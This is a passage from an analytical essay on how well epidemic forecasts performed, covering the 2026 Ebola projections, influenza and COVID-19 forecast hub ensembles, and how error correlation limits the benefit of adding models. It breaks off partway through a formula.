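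The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because the 2012 outbreak had only 62 cases and the Epiforecasts interval for R0 in the 2026 epidemic, 1.29 to 3.06, contains both values. Mooring and colleagues found that the R0 values in the simulations they kept were almost identical to the ones they had assumed at the start. They had learned almost nothing about R0 from the deaths, as one would expect so early in an epidemic. Agreement from another team that used the same published values would therefore have added little evidence about R0.

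### Curves that levelled off too soon

The projections by Mwenebitu and colleagues are easier to check because they are for confirmed cases. They fitted growth curves to the cumulative count from 21 situation reports, covering 14 May to 14 July, and extended two of the curves to 14 January 2027. Their third scenario assumed that new cases would continue at the average for the last two weeks of data, 47.6 a day.

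| Scenario | 14 August | 14 October | 14 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 2,388 | 2,434 | 2,435 (95% range 2,182–2,722) |
| Gompertz curve | 2,898 | 3,428 | 3,508 (95% range 3,049–4,110) |
| 47.6 cases a day | 3,550 | 6,456 | 10,839 |

The confirmed count on 14 August was 4,665, higher than all three. *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness* reports that it had reached 4,381 by 9 August. That was less than four weeks after the last data point, and the count was already above the top of both curves' ranges for the following January. WHO counted 6,757 cases on 7 September, more than the constant scenario gives for mid-October. By 17 November the count had also passed that scenario's figure for January.

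Better testing and the data backlog can explain only part of this. The Gompertz curve has a ceiling of 3,512 cases, which allowed for about 1,440 more after 14 July. The DRC reported 3,721 more by 26 August, so the curve could match the underlying epidemic only if over 60% of those were artefacts of reporting. Spread to new provinces isn't the main explanation either, because 79% of the increase was in Ituri, which already had 90% of the cases in July.

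The logistic and Gompertz curves went wrong because they can represent a fall in the growth rate of the cumulative count only as the approach to a ceiling. That rate had fallen from 0.09 per day in early June to 0.024 per day in mid-July, but it falls even when the epidemic isn't slowing. For example, a steady 47.6 cases a day is a 3.4% increase when the total is 1,406 and a 2.3% increase when it is 2,073.

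The fitted parameters imply that daily cases peaked around 25 June on both curves, then fell by 14 July to 28 a day on the logistic curve and 38 on the Gompertz curve. Reported daily cases instead dipped to about 30 in mid-June and then rose again, averaging 48 in the first half of July. The dip may have contributed to the curves' error, much as a false dip led to errors in most of the models in the simulated Ebola challenge. The rise was visible in the data before anyone made the projections, and plotting daily cases next to the fitted curves would have shown that both curves were falling while cases were rising.

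#### Agreement produced by a constraint

Mwenebitu and colleagues also fitted the Richards curve, which has an extra parameter for its shape. Its ceiling was 3,486 cases, within 1% of the Gompertz ceiling. On its face, this looks like useful support for the Gompertz projection, because a more flexible model gave nearly the same final size.

The researchers had required the shape parameter to be at least 0.01, to exclude solutions they considered biologically implausible. The best fit was at exactly 0.01, where a Richards curve is practically the same as a Gompertz curve, so the two models had agreed because of the limit. When the researchers removed it, the Richards curve fitted the data better, with a typical error of 19 cases instead of 34, and its ceiling rose above 24,000. Mwenebitu and colleagues conclude that data up to mid-July weren't enough to determine the epidemic's final size.

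#### What earlier projections would have shown

The same researchers tested how well the Gompertz curve would have projected the 14 July total of 2,073 by fitting it to the data available at four earlier dates.

| Last situation report used | Days ahead | Projected total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 39 | 22 | 1,514 | −27.0% |
| No. 44 | 17 | 1,620 | −21.9% |
| No. 50 | 11 | 1,820 | −12.2% |
| No. 55 | 6 | 1,956 | −5.6% |

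All four projections were too low. The errors shrink down the table, but this may not mean that the curve improved as data accumulated, because the later projections also looked fewer days ahead and the error per day ahead stayed close to 1% throughout. The projection for 14 August, 31 days ahead, was 38% too low, or about 1.2% per day.

Mwenebitu and colleagues warn against generalising from these four tests because they all have the same target and use overlapping data. They are right, but the tests still gave a better indication of what was coming than the curve's close fit to past data or its 95% range. That range covers scatter around the fitted curve but not the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

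The researchers called their figures "conditional planning scenarios" and said that they shouldn't serve as upper limits. Like CDC, they gave no probabilities for the scenarios, so the set as a whole can't be scored with a measure such as the WIS. CDC's scenarios depended on how many patients health workers could isolate, which is at least partly under human control and can be measured separately from the number of cases. The saturating scenarios depended instead on cases continuing to follow a particular curve, which nobody can choose and which can be checked only by looking at the cases. By 14 August, the condition had clearly failed for both curves. A planner who had treated the three scenarios as the range of likely outcomes would have been short of beds within a month.

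### An early estimate from forecasters

Forecasting sites offer a different kind of estimate, because participants can use any information, including news reports and other people's models. On Metaculus' *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), the combined forecast of 34 participants was 187 deaths by 31 May, and the result was 301. In early June, the estimate on a related Metaculus question was 1,442 confirmed cases by 1 September and 3,680 by the end of the outbreak.

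ECDC's *Ebola disease outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda* (2026) reports 6,250 confirmed cases in the DRC on 1 September, more than four times the estimate of 1,442. The count passed that estimate in early July, and by 9 August it was well above the figure for the whole outbreak. Only nine people seem to have forecast on that question, so the result is weak evidence of how good such forecasters are in general. But their forecasts were too low, as the growth curves' were, even though they weren't tied to any particular equation. They may have reasoned from the size of past outbreaks, nearly all of which had been far smaller.

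### The 2014 projection

The best-known Ebola projection missed in the opposite direction. In September 2014, CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million cases by 20 January 2015 without further interventions or changes in behaviour. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. The 1.4 million included a correction for unreported cases, and both the international response and people's behaviour changed a great deal, so this figure, like the isolation scenarios of 2026, can't be scored as a forecast. The early case counts from West Africa were no better a guide to 2026. *Notes from the Field* gives 759 suspected, probable or confirmed cases for the first 100 days of that epidemic, compared with more than 5,500 confirmed cases in the DRC by the same stage in 2026. Anyone who had learned from 2014 to discount alarming Ebola projections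 would have been poorly prepared for 2026, when the reassuring projections were the first to prove wrong.

### How much one epidemic can show

The logistic curve, the Gompertz curve, the constant scenario and the Metaculus estimate were all too low because reported cases kept climbing through July and August. Since their errors share a cause, they aren't four separate pieces of evidence. If health workers had stopped transmission in Ituri in mid-July, all four would have looked much better, and critics would probably have criticized CDC's 65% instead.

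A single epidemic can disprove a general claim, such as that curves which fit past cases closely will also forecast well, but it can't show how often such curves fail. The 2026 projections also attract attention largely because the epidemic became so big, which introduces selection bias. The outbreaks of 2007 and 2012 each ended within six months, and a curve that levelled off early would have been broadly right about both. Estimating how often agreeing models are wrong requires forecasts from many outbreaks and seasons, including uneventful ones, with every forecast recorded before the outcome is known.

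## Real-time forecast hubs: how ensembles did through growth, peak and decline

Forecast hubs keep a record that a single outbreak can't provide. Teams submit forecasts for the same targets in the same format, usually every week. The hub stores each forecast with its date, and analysts later score them all by the same method. A team can't adjust its model once the outcome is known, hide its bad weeks or choose the target that suits it best. Outside the hubs, these problems are common enough to matter. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of published COVID-19 models in which half gave no probabilities and about a quarter had no performance evaluation.

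Cramer and colleagues scored 3,555 submissions for US deaths, including 230 that teams sent or updated more than 24 hours after the deadline. Those teams had to declare that they were correcting a coding error and had used only data available before the deadline. Analysts also have some freedom in how they score forecasts after the fact. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* limited that freedom by being registered in advance. Thirteen teams took part over ten weeks in autumn 2020. The ensemble did well, especially on coverage, but it didn't clearly beat the best single models.

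### Influenza in the United States

CDC has run an influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, in every season but one since 2013–14. In the latest season, teams forecast weekly hospital admissions from November 2025 to May 2026. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 34 teams submitted forecasts from 53 models, and 39 models had enough forecasts to be scored. The median ensemble ranked seventh and was one of 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

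Google's AI model came first, according to *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026). Six models beat the ensemble, but a health department would have had to pick one of them in November to benefit. The ensemble has been a safer choice over the years. It ranked second in 2021–22, when only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline, and fifth in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024). *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten seasons and found the ensemble among the top performers in every one, while no type of model was consistently best.

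In 2025–26, the ensemble did worst when admissions were changing fastest. Admissions began to rise in mid-November, peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December and then fell. CDC reports that the ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the increase in late December and the decrease in mid-January, so the forecasts were first too low and then too high.

The peak was hard to recognise even from the data. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* for the week ending 27 December described influenza activity as still increasing, and that week turned out to be the peak for admissions. The description was correct, because an epidemic is by definition higher in its peak week than in the week before. The latest count therefore looks like continued growth until a lower one follows.

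Results from two years earlier show a similar pattern. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models. It was also one of nine models whose 95% intervals contained more than 90% of outcomes over the season. But coverage was lowest in the week of 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked, and the ensemble's 50% interval missed both the rise in November and the decline in January. The seasonal average does not show that the intervals were less reliable in late December than in March.

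### German models that turned too early

In *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*, Schienle (2026) reports on a hub that mainly forecast visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Eight models covered these targets. Because later reports change the most recent counts, the forecasts also relied on nowcasts, which estimate what those counts will be once all the reports have arrived.

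Most of the hub's models beat simple benchmarks, and the forecasts were well calibrated overall, meaning their intervals contained about the right share of outcomes. But many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. They predicted that severe infections would start falling in late January, but the decline didn't start until mid-February. The ensemble was among the best performers, but unlike ensembles in earlier related projects, it didn't consistently beat the individual models.

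This is the clearest hub example of different models making the same mistake. Their median can't remove a mistake that most of them share. A hospital manager who saw several models agree on a peak in late January could have started releasing extra staff while admissions were still rising.

The flatness is weaker evidence of a shared bias than the early turn is. Suppose a forecaster knows that weekly admissions will peak at 1,000, with 700 in the weeks on either side and 400 two weeks away, but thinks the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5. The possible values are 400, 700 and 1,000 for weeks 3 and 5, and 700, 700 and 1,000 for week 4. The median forecast is 700 in all three weeks, even though every possible curve reaches 1,000. A central forecast can therefore look too flat because the forecaster doesn't know when the peak will come. This uncertainty doesn't favour an early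 turn over a late one, though.

The early turn may have had several causes. Models that learn a typical peak date from past seasons will all turn too early when the peak comes late. Some nowcasts were also too high in early January because of the Christmas break, which could have made the following weeks look like a slowdown. With only one peak to study, it's hard to tell these explanations apart or know whether the same models would turn too early again.

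### COVID-19 deaths in the United States

Cramer and colleagues scored 556,050 predictions of weekly deaths from the COVID-19 hubs, made over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble had the best relative weighted interval score of the 28 models, 0.61, so its error was 39% lower than the baseline's. Two individual models came close, with 0.63 and 0.64. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, while coverage for the individual models ranged from 31% to 93%.

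The ensemble was also the most consistent model. It was the only one to rank in the top half for more than 75% of the outcomes it forecast, but it made the best forecast less often than any other model. A median forecast tends to behave this way because it stays near the middle of the group, so it is rarely the closest to the outcome or the furthest from it.

The ensemble's worst four-week-ahead forecasts were for the week ending 5 December 2020, as the winter wave was building. Their average WIS was 111.7, compared with 70.1 for the baseline over the whole period, and 15 of the 26 other models beat the ensemble that week. Its worst week for one-week-ahead forecasts was in mid-January 2021, when 9 of the 26 beat it.

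Suppose five models forecast 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 deaths. If 1,020 people die, no model beats the median forecast of 1,000. If 2,000 die, two models do, because 1,100 and 1,200 are closer. When a large group of models all miss on the same side, about half will beat the median. The December figure of 15 out of 26 is therefore roughly what we would expect if nearly every model had forecast too few deaths. It isn't proof, since the WIS also depends on the width of the intervals and the score is an average over 50 states.

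Even in that week, the ensemble beat both the baseline and the models' average score. A planner who picked a model at random would have had a slightly better than even chance of beating the ensemble, but could also have done far worse.

Cramer and colleagues also looked at selected states during four waves. The models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained it at least 95% of the time, but only because they were very wide. The central forecasts for those two states were still too low as deaths rose and too high as they fell.

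### COVID-19 cases in the United States

Cases are harder to forecast than deaths. A rise in reported cases gives some warning of deaths, but the usual surveillance data give no similarly clear warning of a rise in cases. Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts by 24 teams, made between summer 2020 and December 2021. At state level, only seven of 22 models beat the baseline.

The ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of reported case counts in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, this was true of state counts even one week ahead. CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021, after coverage had repeatedly fallen this low. In the last set, published as Omicron was spreading, the reported number was outside the 95% interval for most locations at every horizon from one to four weeks.

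To see how accuracy changed over a wave, the researchers used the estimated reproduction number to label each forecast week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir (the low point between waves).

| Phase of the week being forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Increasing | Too few cases |
| Peak | Too few cases for most teams, too many for several |
| Decreasing | Too many cases |
| Nadir | Often a further decline that didn't come, but the best coverage |

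In many of the worst periods, the ensemble and other models had forecast a possible or probable change in the right direction but underestimated its speed. The models could therefore agree on the correct direction but a badly wrong rate.

Differences in how the two studies group forecasts explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the earlier finding by Gibson and colleagues that lowering forecasts around peaks makes them more accurate. Lopez and colleagues group forecasts by the week being forecast. A forecast for the peak week, made three weeks earlier, can be too low because growth was faster than expected. A forecast the same team makes in the peak week for three weeks later can be too high because growth has stopped, and this error counts towards the decreasing phase.

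The baseline always forecasts no change, so its central forecast is wrong whenever cases are rising or falling quickly. It still outscored most teams in both of those phases because its intervals were wider. Most teams would have scored better with wider intervals, even with the same central forecasts. Only the hub's ensemble and one other model, LNQ-ens1, beat the baseline in all four phases.

Flat forecasts have another advantage near a peak. Counts change little for a week or two, so a forecast of no change is close to the truth even though the model has not predicted the peak. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that influenza models with flat predictions, or ones that drifted back towards an average, did well around the peak. A cubic regression, which tends to continue growth almost exponentially, did worst.

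### European forecasts by horizon

The European COVID-19 hub covered 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. Sherratt and colleagues compared its ensemble with 29 of the 48 submitted models. Across countries and forecast horizons, the ensemble beat 83% of the models' scores for cases and 91% of their scores for deaths.

The ensemble's advantage over the baseline shrank at longer horizons, especially for cases. For cases, the median relative WIS across countries rose from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, when the ensemble was only 10% better than assuming no change. For deaths, it rose only from 0.69 to 0.76. The intervals for cases were well calibrated one week ahead but increasingly overconfident after that, while the 95% intervals for deaths stayed well calibrated at all four horizons.

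Sherratt and colleagues attribute this partly to the speed of transmission. One COVID-19 case typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a four-week case forecast covers several rounds of infection that haven't happened yet. It stays valid only if transmission and testing remain stable. Deaths lag behind infections, so death forecasts are less affected by such changes.

The researchers also combined the stored forecasts in other ways. The table shows the scores of two unweighted ensembles, each divided by the baseline's score.

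| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, median | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Cases, mean | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Deaths, median | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Deaths, mean | 1.81 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 0.84 |

The median of the one-week death forecasts scored 39% better than the baseline, while the mean of the same forecasts scored 81% worse. Hub ensembles have therefore done well partly because they use the median.

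When new variants arrived in Europe, some models accounted for them much better than others, and the ensemble's forecasts became very uncertain. That uncertainty was at least a warning not to rely on the central estimate. In the US, the intervals of case forecasts were too narrow during the growth of the Delta and Omicron waves, so readers had too little warning.

A newer European hub, RespiCast, has collected forecasts of respiratory illness for 26 countries. Over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25, its ensemble beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026). Its intervals were again somewhat too narrow. The ensemble also did relatively worse in certain weeks, and the researchers suggest that likely reasons include fewer participating teams, reporting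 delays and the course of the epidemic.

### Good averages and bad weeks

The best argument for relying on ensembles is that the alternatives are usually worse. Even in the growth phases, the US case ensemble beat the baseline and most of the individual models. Someone who abandoned it in November 2020 would have needed to know which model to use instead, and recent performance is not always a good guide. Frutos and colleagues note that giving more weight to recently successful models worked well for COVID-19 deaths, where the models' skill was stable, but less well for cases, where it varied from week to week.

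The counterargument is that a forecast can outperform others and still be of little use to a hospital. Accuracy averaged over a season mostly reflects quiet weeks, when a correct prediction that admissions will stay about the same changes few decisions. The forecast matters most when admissions are about to double, which is also when its prediction intervals are most likely to miss the actual number.

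I think both arguments are right, but low coverage during a surge can exaggerate the case against the ensemble.

A 95% interval should miss 5% of the time, and the misses tend to come when something unusual happens. Suppose a forecaster's intervals miss in 5 of 100 weeks, and all five misses fall within the 10 weeks of fastest growth. Coverage is then 95% overall, as intended, but only 50% in those 10 weeks.

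This partly defends the influenza ensemble, which had good coverage over the 2023–24 season, but not the COVID-19 case forecasts. Lopez and colleagues found that, over the whole period, most models' 95% intervals contained far fewer than 95% of outcomes, and some contained as few as 23%. Rapid growth is also often visible while it is happening, so forecasters could have widened their intervals.

Cramer and colleagues point out that judging models only by how they did at turning points would reward forecasters who constantly predict dramatic change. If weekly admissions are 100 for 45 weeks and 200 for five surge weeks, a forecaster who always says 200 is perfect in the surge weeks, while one who always says 100 is off by 100 in each. Over all 50 weeks, however, the first forecaster's average error is 90 and the second's is 10.

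CDC now publishes its influenza forecasts with a standing warning that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes. The forecast ranges can also be very wide. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026* (2026) forecast between 1,900 and 12,400 admissions for the week ending 28 March. The top of that range is more than six times the bottom. The width reflects real uncertainty, but it makes the range a poor basis for deciding how many nurses to schedule.

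A sensible planner would use the ensemble by default and trust its intervals less when counts are changing quickly. Lopez and colleagues recommend reading case forecasts alongside other indicators, such as hospital admissions and current estimates of the reproduction number.

### What comparisons within a hub can't show

It is hard to tell from hub rankings which model structure works best, because each structure comes with a particular team, its data and its way of tuning the model. The best models of US deaths included both mechanistic and mostly statistical ones. Cramer and colleagues explain that the hub didn't collect experiments in which a team ran the same model with and without one feature, so any comparison of features would be confounded by other differences between the models.

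Teams also differ in experience. Hines and colleagues found that teams that had taken part in FluSight for more years tended to be more accurate, with a statistically significant association in four seasons. Teams may improve with practice, or the less accurate ones may drop out. Either way, a model structure favoured by experienced teams will appear more accurate than it is.

The labels for model types are also rough. For the 2023–24 season, CDC assigned them largely by searching for keywords in the teams' own descriptions, then asked the teams to review the result. "Renewal" counted as mechanistic and "Bayesian" as AI or machine learning, so a compartmental model fitted with Bayesian statistics would have had both labels. Hines and colleagues report that statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models in the seasons up to 2019–20, but not consistently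 in later ones. The reason for the shift is unclear because the scoring method also changed between those periods, as did the forecasting target, from influenza-like illness to hospital admissions.

Teams also join and leave. LNQ-ens1, which had the best US case forecasts by most measures, stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Relative scores adjust for missing forecasts by comparing models on the targets they share, but they can't show how LNQ-ens1 would have performed during Delta or Omicron. LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models, with weights that the team chose by hand each week, and Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell whether its accuracy came from the models, the data or the weighting.

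The ensemble's membership changes for the same reason. In 2025–26, CDC's FluSight ensemble included ten models that had submitted too few forecasts to be scored individually. In the European hub, up to 15 of the evaluated models forecast cases in Germany one week ahead, but only six forecast deaths in Finland two weeks ahead. A change in the ensemble's accuracy from one season to the next may therefore come from the epidemic, the models or the mix of teams.

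The counts used to score forecasts are also uncertain. Health agencies revise them, and the meaning of a reported COVID-19 case changed as people began testing at home. Sherratt and colleagues excluded forecasts for any week whose count later changed by more than 5%, and for the week after. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it removes some of the weeks when users had the most misleading data. For US cases, at least, Lopez and colleagues got essentially the same results when they left out weeks with revised counts.

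Most hub evaluations cover only forecasts up to four weeks ahead. A good score at that range is weak evidence that a model can predict the height of a distant peak or the final size of an epidemic. Only two teams in the US deaths evaluation made forecasts 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their average WIS at that horizon was 2.9 to 4 times as high as at one week.

The number of forecasts can also overstate how much evidence there is. About 97% of the 9.7 million US case forecasts were for individual counties, and all came from the same 17 months. That period included a late-summer rise in some states, the winter wave, Delta and the beginning of Omicron. Neighbouring places shared many variants, holidays and changes in testing, so forecasts for them were often wrong at the same time.

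The earlier formula for the effective number of models also applies to places. If forecast errors in 50 states had a correlation of 0.5, a week of state forecasts would contain about as much independent information as two forecasts. Adding thousands of counties would barely change that. Hub data can show that ensembles missed the growth of several large waves, but estimating how often this will happen in future depends on the number of separate waves, which is about four for COVID-19 cases in the United States.

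## Ensembles taken apart: does variety of model structure help?

Because forecast hubs keep every submission, analysts can build the ensembles that a hub could have published but didn't. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 210 groups of four. Scoring all of these over the same weeks of the same epidemic shows how an ensemble's size and membership affect its accuracy. Analysts can also compare the models' errors directly, or remove one model at a time and see how much worse the ensemble gets.

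These studies provide less evidence than the number of ensembles suggests. Those 210 groups of four all come from the same ten models and the same epidemic, and any two groups share an average of 1.6 models. Recombining old forecasts also can't show how a type of model that nobody submitted would have affected accuracy.

### How alike the errors are

The average error correlation of 0.60 used earlier comes from forecasts of weekly US COVID-19 cases between July 2020 and December 2022. For each pair of models, Dudley and Eisenberg correlated the residuals (forecast minus reported count). They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the models into families with similar errors. With three families, the average correlation within a family was 0.82, and with four it was 0.91. Many pairs had correlations above 0.95.

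The within-family figures are high partly because the algorithm groups models whose errors are alike, and dividing the models more finely tends to raise the average within-family correlation. The figures still show that the 0.60 is an average of pairs that are nearly identical and pairs that are much less alike. Suppose 27 models split evenly into three families, with a correlation of 0.82 within families and 0.60 overall. The correlation between families is then about 0.50. If each model typically misses by 100, the mean of all 27 typically misses by 78, and the mean of three models, one from each family, typically misses by 82.

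The result also holds with more models. When Dudley and Eisenberg relaxed their entry rules, up to 58 models qualified. Even when they allowed 20 clusters, one contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. By the earlier formula, those 14 are equivalent to about 1.15 models with unrelated errors.

The average correlation of 0.60 has some weaknesses. Different pairs of models overlapped in different periods, which produces some odd results. For example, the IHME model's errors correlated positively with those of the USACE model and negatively with those of the CU models, although USACE and CU were strongly correlated with each other. The correlations also give most weight to the weeks with the largest errors, and they ignore any constant bias because the calculation first subtracts each model's average error. If all the models were usually too low by the same amount, the 0.60 would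 not include that shared error.

As explained earlier, Dudley and Eisenberg overstate how much an ensemble would gain if its models' errors were independent. They also seem too optimistic about partly correlated errors. For 28 models that each beat the baseline by 5%, they expect the ensemble to beat it by around 50% when correlation is "moderate". If moderate means 0.5, the ensemble would beat it by 32%.

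The formula gave an ensemble error of 68% of the baseline's, close to the hub's actual 66%, but it combined a correlation from case forecasts with errors from death forecasts. If the models were equally accurate and unbiased, the death forecasts alone imply a correlation of about 0.56. A true correlation of 0.4 would have given an ensemble error of 56%, and 0.8 would have given 78%, so the formula would not have matched the record if the correlation for deaths had been very different from that for cases.

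### Why a few models do most of the work

How strongly the models' errors are correlated largely determines how many models are worth having. This table shows the typical error of the mean forecast when several unbiased, equally accurate models each typically miss by 100.

| Number of models | Unrelated errors | Error correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 71 | 89 |
| 4 | 50 | 84 |
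| 7 | 38 | 81 |
| 28 | 19 | 78 |

If the models' errors were uncorrelated, going from four models to seven would reduce the ensemble's error by 24%. With a correlation of 0.6, the same increase reduces the error by only 3%, and four models already provide about three-quarters of the improvement over a single model that 28 would.

Real ensembles look much more like the right-hand column. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) built every possible combination of the models in US hubs that met their criteria. They had 15 to 23 models for each of five targets: COVID-19 cases, admissions and deaths, influenza admissions, and influenza-like illness. Every ensemble of more than three models beat the baseline. For influenza admissions, going from four models to seven improved the average score by 2%.

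In the formula, a 2% gain corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.7. This estimate is rough, because the ensembles used medians, the score was the WIS, and a shared bias would also make the gain smaller. But it is another sign, from a different disease, that the models' errors were far from independent.

The European evidence is similar. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) recombined COVID-19 forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France, made on 52 dates between March 2021 and March 2022. It compared each median ensemble with the median of all available models. For most countries and targets, accuracy improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models. After that, it levelled off or improved slowly, although forecasts of deaths in Poland kept getting moderately better. With few exceptions,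 ensembles of four or more models beat the naive baseline.

Larger ensembles also performed more consistently. In the US influenza data, going from four models to seven reduced the interquartile range of the ensembles' scores (the width of the middle half) by 56.5%. An organiser who can't tell good models from bad ones therefore takes less risk with seven.

Some of this narrowing comes from the study design. Two groups of four drawn from ten models share 1.6 members on average, and two groups of eight share 6.4. Only one group of ten is possible, so the range must shrink to zero at that size. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found the narrowing among small ensembles, some of which had no members in common.

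### Mixed and single-type ensembles

Becker and colleagues also tested directly whether variety of structure helps. They used the teams' descriptions to classify each model as mechanistic, semi-mechanistic or statistical, and compared ensembles of a single type with mixed ensembles of the same size. The two groups had similar ranges of scores, especially when the ensembles contained more than two models. The researchers then measured the distance between the models' predictions and found no clear relationship between that distance and the ensemble's accuracy.

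They contrast this with theoretical accounts in which disagreement among accurate models reduces the ensemble's error. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because those accounts rely on an identity linking an ensemble's error to its spread. The identity always holds for the squared error of a mean, but it implies that a more varied ensemble is more accurate only if its members are as accurate on average as those of the less varied one.

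Suppose four models each typically miss by 100 and have an error correlation of 0.8, while another four each typically miss by 115 and have a correlation of 0.5. The second group's forecasts are almost twice as far apart, with an expected spread of 81 instead of 45. But the mean forecast typically misses by 92 in the first group and 91 in the second, because the extra variety only offsets the larger errors of the individual models. A comparison of many such ensembles would find no relationship between variety and accuracy, even though correlated errors limited the accuracy of all of them.

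A label such as "mechanistic" is also a poor measure of how independent a model's errors are. A compartmental model and a renewal-equation model have different labels, but if both fit the same case counts and assume transmission will stay at its latest level, they will tend to overshoot the same peak. Two compartmental models can differ more than these two do if only one accounts for changes in people's movements. Sherratt notes in *Collaborative outbreak modelling for decision support* (2024) that models can produce similar numbers from very different assumptions about how an epidemic works.

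A model's accuracy is also hard to predict from its label. In *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on forecast accuracy*, Sherratt, Grah and colleagues analysed 47 models from the European hub and adjusted their scores for the difficulty of each forecast, which depended on factors such as the country, the date and the course of the epidemic. After this adjustment, the differences between types of model became minimal. Models built for a single country did slightly better than models that covered several.

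The way hubs combine forecasts can also hide the benefit of an unusual model. Suppose four models forecast 900, 950, 1,000 and 1,050 admissions, a fifth forecasts 2,000, and the outcome is 1,500. Without the fifth model, the mean and the median are both 975. Adding it raises the mean to 1,180 but the median only to 1,000. The fifth model correctly predicted that admissions would be much higher than the other forecasts, but it barely changed the median. Using the median can't explain why gains level off after about four models, because Becker and colleagues got very similar curves when they repeated that experiment with the mean. It could still be one reason that mixed ensembles had no clear advantage.

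Becker and colleagues also had few single-type ensembles. If a pool consists of five mechanistic, three semi-mechanistic and two statistical models, only 5 of the 210 possible four-model ensembles are of a single type. All five are mechanistic, and any two of them share three of their four models. A moderate advantage for mixed ensembles would be hard to detect in such a comparison.

The models in the two studies may also have differed in a more basic way. Becker and colleagues explain that their European pool contained no nearly identical models and no clearly poor ones, so they can't rule out that near-copies would make an ensemble worse. The US data contained many pairs of models whose errors had correlations above 0.95. The European study's advice to collect about four to six models and take an unweighted median is therefore safer for a pool like its own than for one dominated by a single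 large family of models.

Variety can still be useful, but this weakens a common argument for trusting agreement. When a mechanistic and a statistical model give the same forecast, their different labels are little reason to treat the forecasts as independent evidence. A record of the two models missing at different times, or in different directions, would be a much better reason.

### Sixteen Zika models with one core

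Hubs can't separate the effect of a model's structure from the skill of the team that runs it. Oidtman, Omodei and colleagues (2021), in *Trade-offs between individual and ensemble forecasts of an emerging infectious disease*, avoided this problem by building all the models themselves. They made 16 versions of one model of the 2015–2016 Zika epidemic in Colombia, and updated them with the same method every four weeks. The versions combined:

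- four assumptions about how people move between the country's departments (its main regions), including no movement at all
- two assumptions about whether the reproduction number changes over time with temperature and mosquitoes
- one or two introductions of the virus into the country

The researchers scored forecasts of when each department's epidemic would start, when it would peak and how high the peak would be. On average, an equally weighted ensemble of the 16 models beat each of its members on all three. But early in the epidemic, a few models that included movement beat the ensemble by up to 1%. In some departments on the Caribbean coast, models with movement and a fixed reproduction number were about 10% better than the ensemble at forecasting the week of the peak.

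All 16 models shared their transmission equations and would usually be classed as a single type, but some of their differences produced errors that offset one another, which helps an ensemble. Around the national peak, models with movement between departments tended to forecast too many cases, and models without it tended to forecast too few. Towards the end, temperature and mosquito conditions became more favourable for the virus in many departments, so the models that followed those conditions forecast a resurgence. Cases kept falling, as the models with a fixed reproduction number had predicted.

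Other differences seem to have added little. The researchers found no clear pattern in how useful it was to assume one introduction or two, and they suggest that a single introduction may have led to most of the transmission. If so, models that differed only in this assumption were nearly identical, and the ensemble effectively contained fewer than 16 distinct models.

Because different assumptions were useful at different times, Oidtman and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the models that had been doing best. This made the forecasts slightly worse, with a root-mean-square error of 0.705 compared with 0.640 for equal weights. The researchers remark that "it is almost as if the ensemble weights require their own forecast". By the time the data showed which assumption suited the current phase of the epidemic, the epidemic could be moving into another.

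This was a retrospective study of one epidemic, without the reporting delays of real-time work. It also varied only three assumptions. All 16 models assumed that the share of infections reported as cases stayed constant, and none included sexual transmission of Zika. If either of these shared assumptions had been badly wrong, close agreement among the models would not have revealed the error.

### What a single model contributes

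Analysts can measure how each model affects the ensemble instead of sorting models by type. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) defines a model's importance as the difference between the ensemble's score with the model and its score without it. A positive value means the ensemble scores better with the model.

For a mean of single-number forecasts, it is easy to work out when a new model helps. Suppose an ensemble would have n members including the new one, the others have an average error of a, and the new model has an error of e. The ensemble's error is then

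((n − 1)a + e) / n

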